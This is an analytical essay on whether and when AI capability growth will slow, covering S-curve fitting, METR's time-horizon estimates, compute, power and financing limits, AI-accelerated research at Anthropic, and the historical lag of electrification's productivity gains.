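The forecasters who were wrong about solar power and processor clock speeds had good figures for past growth but misjudged when it would slow. If growth follows an S-curve, even accurate early figures contain almost no information about when it will slow.

### The ceiling and the midpoint cancel out

With K for the ceiling, t₀ for the midpoint and r for the steepness, the logistic curve is

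X(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters:

X(t) ≈ K e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K e^(−r t₀)) × e^(rt)

On a logarithmic chart, the slope of the early data gives r, and their height gives the product K e^(−r t₀). The data can't separate the ceiling K from the midpoint t₀. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time (ln 2 / r) later, K doubles, e^(−r t₀) halves, and the early data stay the same. The same is true of a ceiling 1,024 times higher and a midpoint ten doubling times later.

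The 1 in the denominator still lowers the S-curve slightly early on. At any moment, the percentage by which the S-curve is below the matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 2% of its ceiling, it is 2% below the exponential. The next table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and triples every year with two S-curves that grow at the same rate early on.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
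|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 81 | 75 | 80 |
| 5 | 243 | 195 | 237 |
| 6 | 729 | 422 | 679 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 686 | 1,795 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 868 | 3,962 |

After three years, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the figures by about 2%. If each measurement could be off by a factor of two, the curve would not fall short of the exponential by that much until it reached half its ceiling, which is the inflection point. Averaging many measurements helps, but a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate can account for most of an early shortfall.

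### A slowdown that may not lead to a peak

Even a visible slowdown may not show where growth will end. Castro, Ares and colleagues studied this problem in Spain's first wave of COVID-19 in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (2020). In their model, people enter confinement at one rate, and some leave it at another because they have essential jobs or break the rules. They fitted the model to official figures up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after Spain's lockdown began, when growth in active cases had already slowed.

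The model matched the past well, but parameter values that fitted the data led to nearly opposite forecasts, with cases levelling off in some and continuing to grow exponentially at a lower rate in others. Castro and colleagues put the chance that the existing measures would produce a peak at 26%. Cases did peak, around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

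An earlier version of the paper, *Predictability* (2020), gives parameter values from the middle of the fitted range. With these values, active cases double every 1.7 days before lockdown and still double about once a month during it. About 10% of susceptible people remain outside confinement in the long run, and that share would have to fall below 5% for cases to decline. Whether cases declined or kept growing therefore depended on a fairly small difference in behaviour, which two weeks of data could not measure precisely enough.

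Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated error-free figures from their own model, fitted the model to the growth phase, and still got a wide range of possible futures. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. AI has also had a slowdown without a peak. Growth in the computing power of chips sold fell from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5×, then held roughly steady.

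### How METR estimates time horizons

The argument over whether AI is slowing has centred on METR's time horizons. METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for about 29% of the tasks, METR instead uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes.

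Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its modelling choices. In a slightly simpler form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths and has nothing to do with growth over time. Dates come in only afterwards, when METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential trend is therefore a finding from the data and not an assumption of the method.

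METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work for two hours.

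METR's estimate of the doubling time has changed with the tasks and the period.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | recent leading models | 3.6 months | 10× |

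The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that update's doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

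Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, which raises annual growth from 4.6× to 6.9×. Switching to the new tasks lowered the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. However, growth also sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

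### How precise the horizons are

Error bars on time horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, according to METR's (2026) note on their limitations. They became much wider in 2026 as models succeeded at most of the available tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

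METR had too few long tasks to make a much better estimate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes also lowered its horizon, to 9 hours. This happened because better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

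The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all the variations. Doubling every horizon does not change the slope on a logarithmic chart. The analysis could not test whether the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which would affect the slope.

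Even a precise horizon would apply only to work similar to the tasks used to measure it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in companies' real research.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow.

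METR had rejected S-curves because it saw no slowdown and because small changes in early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The algebra supports the second reason. But being unable to estimate a ceiling is not evidence that it is far away, and Ge and colleagues were right that the data could not rule out a nearby one.

Their own fit depended on the seemingly minor choice to minimise squared errors in the horizons themselves. METR's fit minimises squared errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Suppose a curve gives 130 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160 minutes, and 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4. The errors are 30 and 4 minutes, so after squaring, the first counts 56 times as much as the second. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are 0.3 doublings and one doubling, so after squaring, the second counts 11 times as much as the first.

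A fit to raw lengths therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. Their horizons rose in roughly a straight line in 2025, from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 94 for o3 in April, 138 for GPT-5 in August and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so the best-fitting S-curve has its midpoint among these models. But doubling every seven months from o3's 94 minutes would have given about 190 minutes in November, and the difference from 173 is well within an error of a factor of two.

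Logarithms are the better choice here because errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizons themselves. Ge and colleagues report that their S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but only the S-curve was fitted to minimize that error. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Changing the method does not settle when growth will slow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four shapes to the success rates on individual tasks: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Steady exponential growth projected a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the faster of the accelerating curves projected it in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never reached it. A commenter objected that models from before 2023 would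 favour some shapes over others. The author added them, and the fits remained almost equally good.

### Multiplied S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on the base language model's ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, which developers began to train into models in 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base models had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026.

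When S-curves are multiplied, their growth factors multiply too. If three components each triple every year, the total grows 27× a year. When one component levels off, the total grows 9× a year. When a second does, it grows 3× a year, and when the third does, it stops growing. A new component can speed growth up again, so a series of breakthroughs can look like one long exponential. The model levels off because it contains only two components. Ge and colleagues say that curve fitting can't show whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that this is a question for people who know the technology.

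They also assumed that the components multiply, which they say needs much more evidence. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to offer an alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

### What later models scored

The ceiling of the simple S-curve is twice its level at the inflection point. Leading models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling must have been near 200 minutes. METR had already published a figure of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15. The interval for that figure ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not have refuted the curve.

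Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with a ceiling of 200 minutes. Its horizon was about 720 minutes, or 430 without the public tasks, and even the bottom of its 95% interval was above 300. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised some recent models' scores, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

The old exponential trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level gives about six hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February. The multiplied S-curves gave forecasts similar to METR's until that July and then levelled off. They put reasoning at half its ceiling in June, which left room for roughly one more doubling, to perhaps 12 hours, unless base models could still improve a lot. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, a working week. Growth may still follow an S-curve, but its ceiling would have to be much higher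 than either fit implied.

### The "as long again" rule

In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander put the Pennsylvania paper first in his list of slowdowns predicted too early. His rule, often called Lindy's Law, is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He compares it to walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is quite likely if the last was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago.

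The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is a years old will last at least x more years if that share is at most a/(a + x), which has probability a/(a + x). Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019. The trend was therefore seven years old in 2026, which gives his 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within two more years.

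That 22% depends on the version of the rule. Alexander says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median in this formula. The average is infinite, because a few trends last an extremely long time. The simplest way to make the average seven years is to square the fraction, which raises the chance of ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

The starting date matters just as much. Training compute for notable models has been growing quickly since 2010, so the rule gives that 16-year-old trend an 11% chance of ending within two years. The faster growth in time horizons dates from about 2024, so the rule gives it a 50% chance. All these starting dates are defensible, and the rule provides no basis for choosing among them.

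People also don't look at trends at random moments. Hardly anyone asked in 2019 how long AI progress would last, and many people ask now because AI has become large and expensive. If trends tend to attract attention late, the rule will overestimate how much longer they will last.

A more basic objection is that the rule is based only on the trend's age, not its size. Training compute has grown about 5× a year, and seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 78,000. Whether anyone could build or pay for that much has little to do with how long the growth has lasted. The rule also predicts only that a trend will change, which could mean that it speeds up, as the growth in time horizons did in 2024.

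Alexander accepts much of this. He doubts that the probability formula has a clear meaning for AI and offers the rule only to people who reject the detailed models. For them, it is a reasonable check on overconfidence. Anyone who is sure that AI will stall within two years, or sure that it won't, should be able to name a cause.

### Stacked S-curves

Technologies often grow through a series of S-curves, as aircraft did with successive kinds of engine. Suppose a new method arrives every two years, grows about 20-fold a year at first, and has a ceiling ten times higher than the previous method's. The combined total then alternates between growing 2.4× one year and 4.1× the next, an average of about 3.2× a year. On a logarithmic chart, it looks like an almost straight line with slight waves.

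Suppose that no further method arrives. In the year after the last method reaches its midpoint, the total grows 1.7×, compared with 2.4× in an ordinary slow year. With noisy measurements, most observers would take this for another lull. The following year, the total grows only 4%. Until then, data on the total look almost the same whether or not another method is coming.

To predict a slowdown, a forecaster needs evidence about the methods behind the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, argued that the recent pace came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. The post therefore expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures do not show a slowdown yet, but later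 data can test the prediction because it includes a cause and a date.

### An exponential and a straight line from the same progress

Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since late 2024. Both can be true because the index uses a different scale. Epoch AI builds it with item-response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, and a model's chance of success on a test depends on the gap between the two. Chess Elo ratings work in much the same way.

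METR's formula can be written in these terms. If a model has ability A, its odds of success on a task of length t are e^A / t^β. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so

h = e^(A/β)

If ability rises by the same amount c every year, the horizon multiplies by e^(c/β) every year, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities from METR's data and found that, after rescaling, the estimates almost matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons.

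A straight line on the index therefore doesn't mean that exponential growth has ended, nor does exponential growth in horizons mean that ability is accelerating. If horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis, a slowdown would appear on either scale as a bend in a straight line.

The conversion between the scales is only approximate. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect tasks longer than the current ones to follow the old pattern. If METR's new long tasks turn out to be unusually hard for their length, growth in horizons will seem to slow even if models keep improving as before.

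A straight line can also bend upwards. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have progressed 1.9 times as fast on a related index, called AECI, since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's interval for the speed-up in capabilities more generally runs from about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

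### How long a slowdown could stay hidden

If the doubling time lengthens from T₁ to T₂ months, the old trend and the actual figures will differ by a factor of two after

T₁T₂ / (T₂ − T₁) months

Suppose the doubling time of time horizons went from 3.6 months back to seven. Time horizons would take about seven months to fall to half of what the earlier trend predicted, and a factor of two is the usual error in a single measurement. If the doubling time lengthened only to 4.5 months, cutting growth from 10× a year to about 6×, they would take 18 months to fall that far behind. Researchers might notice sooner, because some errors affect all models alike, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than single measurements. But companies release leading models only every few months, and one disappointing release could be chance.

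Acting on the first weak sign of a slowdown can also be a mistake. Horizons rose in nearly a straight line from February to November 2025, and anyone who took that for the middle of an S-curve would have been wrong by February 2026.

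## What could end growth of several-fold a year

Forecasters can't tell from a fitted curve when growth will slow, but they can look at the resources that growth uses. Larger training runs need more chips, electricity and money, so forecasters can ask when fast-growing demand for one of these will reach the total supply.

Suppose the user's consumption grows by a factor of g each year, the total supply grows by a smaller factor s, and the user starts with a share f of the supply. Its share then grows by g/s a year and reaches 100% after

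ln(1/f) / ln(g/s) years

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows 5× a year, while the supply of computing power from new AI chips grows 2.5×. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. If the share is 2% today, it would reach 100% in 5.6 years, so at least one of the rates would have to change before then.

The 2% figure is illustrative but probably close. If GPT-6 Astra's training took three months, its estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations would have occupied about 350,000 H100s at typical efficiency. That is perhaps 1% to 2% of the AI chips operating in early 2026. Starting from 1% instead would delay the limit by only a year. In practice, developers would stop much earlier, because they need chips to serve customers and test ideas.

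### The labs' share of the world's chips

The same calculation is more realistic when it uses the labs' total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long chips wait between sale and use. Google and Meta owned about another third, but their leading AI labs probably used only half of that. The five labs therefore had less than half of the total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics.

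OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's compute. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. All five labs, starting at 35–45% and growing at the same rate, would need all of the world's compute in about three to three and a half years.

Once the labs can't increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. Each dollar buys 1.49× as much computing power as it did a year earlier, so investment would have to grow 2.7× a year to keep compute growing 4× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world economy. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

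If investment leveled off, growth in computing power would slow gradually. After years in which the amount added annually grew 2.5× a year, flat spending on ever-better chips would still multiply the installed total by about 1.9 in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

### Chips and memory

Chip factories take years to build, so manufacturers can't quickly meet a jump in orders. Memory seems especially tight. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, and the investment bank Jefferies thinks they have unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

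A memory shortage probably raises prices before it limits the number of chips sold. If memory makers charge more, each dollar of investment buys less computing power, so growth in computing power slows even though spending keeps rising. The 30% increase in chip rental prices reported in May 2026 is consistent with a shortage, but it also reflects unusually strong demand.

### Electricity and construction time

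OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity will have grown 2.5× a year since the end of 2025, when it was 1.9 gigawatts. Before that, it grew about 3× a year. Another four years at 2.5× would bring it to about 470 gigawatts at the end of 2031, roughly the average electricity use of the United States.

Analysts disagree about whether power or chips will run short first. A Stanford course page argues that energy is the current bottleneck because energy capacity grows only 15% a year and compute can grow no faster than its scarcest input. But the total supply of electricity limits AI only once AI uses most of it. AI computing power has grown far faster than 15% a year by taking a larger share of the electricity and getting more computation from each watt.

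*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an analyst's talk, instead expects chips and memory to be the limit by 2030. It argues that the United States can easily add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. That might be enough for a while, but at growth of 2.5× a year, OpenAI alone would add 18 gigawatts in 2028 and 45 in 2029.

Even when power is available, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a company whose needs triple every year has to order ten times its present capacity. These lead times also give outsiders some warning of a slowdown. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens by then, growth in the capacity of the largest known site will have slowed from 3.3× a year to about 2.2×.

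### Training data

A common rule of thumb is to increase a language model's size and its training text in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so when compute grows 5× a year, the text needed grows by √5, or about 2.2× a year, which is faster than growth in the amount people write.

Developers have partly escaped this limit by having models practise on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code. They can generate huge numbers of these tasks. This is much harder for work that only people can judge, or whose results take months to appear.

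In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the argument that the need for real-world experience slows AI development. According to this argument, developers of systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents need to learn from failures in real conditions. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. If this is right, AI could keep improving quickly at programming while progress slows in work that is harder to check.

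### Money

AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of the world economy. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the spending of the largest cloud companies and analysts' average forecasts for 2027 onward.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | 1.6× |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.7× |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.9× |
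| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1× |

Analysts expect fast growth to end almost immediately. They may be right, but their forecasts resemble the International Energy Agency's old solar projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth. Analysts have also raised their consensus forecast for AI investment in 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

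The finances of large technology companies give good reason to expect some slowdown. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations had grown 23%. If those trends continue, their combined capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's already did by June, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

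A company that spends more than the cash it brings in can keep building, but to build faster it must borrow, sell shares or use up savings. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in about 3.6 years.

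Bonds are only part of what the companies have promised to pay. The Bank of England puts their total potential exposure, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, at just over $4 trillion (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). This figure isn't a forecast of losses, but the Bank calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area could spread (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

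Anthropic's data centres show how that could happen. The company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, which a company set up for the purpose buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of that debt. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centre projects, and Google promises to cover some of the rent if the tenant can't.

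Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Investors even lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part of the debt. But the guarantees concentrate risk, because if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover losses on the debt just as it lost a major customer for its chips.

The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, and it organised a panel on the problem with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These firms are much smaller than Google or Microsoft, and a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Capital could be the main bottleneck for them but not for a lab with Google and Broadcom behind it, which can borrow on terms that a smaller company can't get.

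### The revenue bound

Growth in AI revenue has a limit that doesn't depend on any particular technology. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry earns nearly $200 billion a year, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy. If revenue triples every year, it will equal the size of today's economy after

ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

It would still be only 2.7% after three years, but 24% after five. With this calculation, You and Bye show that either revenue growth must slow within about six years or AI will have changed the economy dramatically. They don't consider the calculation a reasonable forecast.

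The starting share doesn't need to be exact. At market exchange rates, $200 billion is closer to one six-hundredth of the world economy, which brings the date forward by less than six months. Revenue also differs from economic output, because companies buy from each other and the same work can be counted several times. Total sales are roughly twice total output, but doubling the limit delays the date by less than eight months.

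This growth would become hard to sustain well before year six. On this trend, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue would match the world economy's current annual growth in less than four years (You and Bye). After that, their sales could keep tripling only if customers spent much less on other things or the whole economy grew much faster.

### Revenue and better algorithms

Some of these limits can rise, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on compute to build still better AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about $16 billion a quarter in revenue and spent nearly $10 billion on compute. OpenAI still depended on investors, because its planned compute spending for the year exceeded its annualized revenue.

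The industry as a whole is further from covering its spending. It earns about a fifth of what companies invest in AI each year. If revenue triples every year and investment grows 1.7× a year, revenue will catch up in a little under three years, at about $4.5 trillion a year. Revenue doesn't have to match investment in the same year, since chips and buildings last for several years, but investors are betting on future growth.

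Better algorithms can also make up for slower growth in compute. Researchers often measure progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, effective compute grows 15×. If compute growth then falls to 2.5×, algorithms would have to improve 6× a year to keep the total at 15×. That might be possible if AI does much of the research.

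### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back.

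Few outsiders expected so much acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

The estimated 1.9× speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×, according to EconoTimes. Other ways of analysing the same index give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4×, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other labs do, according to Bot Mutiny's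 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is even less certain. METR's guess is about 80%, but it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed. AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training by itself. Outsiders also can't check the guess because of Anthropic's redactions.

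Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a twofold speed-up would be a large effect. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods alone would have to double the growth rate of effective compute. Methods would have to improve three times as fast if they normally account for half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

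Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is 10×. Anthropic employees gave estimates as high as 12× in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight.

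Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, which is a separate matter. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. A simple version of the calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Anthropic's total compute spending did roughly triple between the first and third quarters of 2026, although much of that served customers.

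### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would also slow AI-assisted research. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. At that rate, any number of doublings would fit into four years, which is impossible, so something else would have to slow the doublings down.

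Now suppose that AI doubles only the labour, while compute for experiments stays fixed. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling labour speeds up research by 2^0.55, or 1.46×. That is slightly less than the 1.5× needed, so the time per doubling rises from 12 months to 12.3 and then 12.6. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, doublings would slow down sharply even with plenty of compute.

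Nobody has measured these numbers well enough to know which case applies. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for, but is not inevitable.

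### How far to trust the dates

The calculations based on shares give the latest date by which one of two growth rates must change, and some of those dates are much more reliable than others. The revenue bound is fairly reliable because 3× a year is so much faster than the economy normally grows. The date when OpenAI and Anthropic would need all the world's AI compute isn't, because it would be 12 years away instead of 5.6 if the world's total grew 3.5× a year instead of 3×, and estimates of these rates aren't precise enough to tell the two apart.

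Such a date also doesn't show which rate will change. The labs' growth might slow to match the chip industry's, or the labs' revenue might pay for the chip industry to grow faster.

Growth can also end long before anything runs out, because lenders or governments change what they are willing to support, as the fibre crash and China's solar reform showed. A model of AI's chips and power stations could not predict such a change.

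## Why effects on the economy lag and when they become visible

Even if AI has enough chips, power and money to keep growing, its effects may take years to show in national statistics. Economists look for them mainly in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, and total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Electricity and computers both spread widely before either measure rose much.

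### Electrification

The standard example of this lag is electrification, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light (Pethokoukis, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, 2023). Factories were also slow to adopt electricity. The figures below come from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

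| Year | Electricity's share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

In the 1890s this share grew by at least 26% a year, yet total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. It then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

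Steam-powered factories ran their machines from one engine through shafts and belts. At first, owners mostly added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. One department could also stop for changes without shutting down the rest.

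Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get these advantages. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of plant, one industry at a time.

The high price of electricity also contributed to the delay. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Waiting until then was probably the right decision for many factories.

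David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity in the 1920s to the combination of electricity and higher wages. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour just as cheap power gave them a way to do it.

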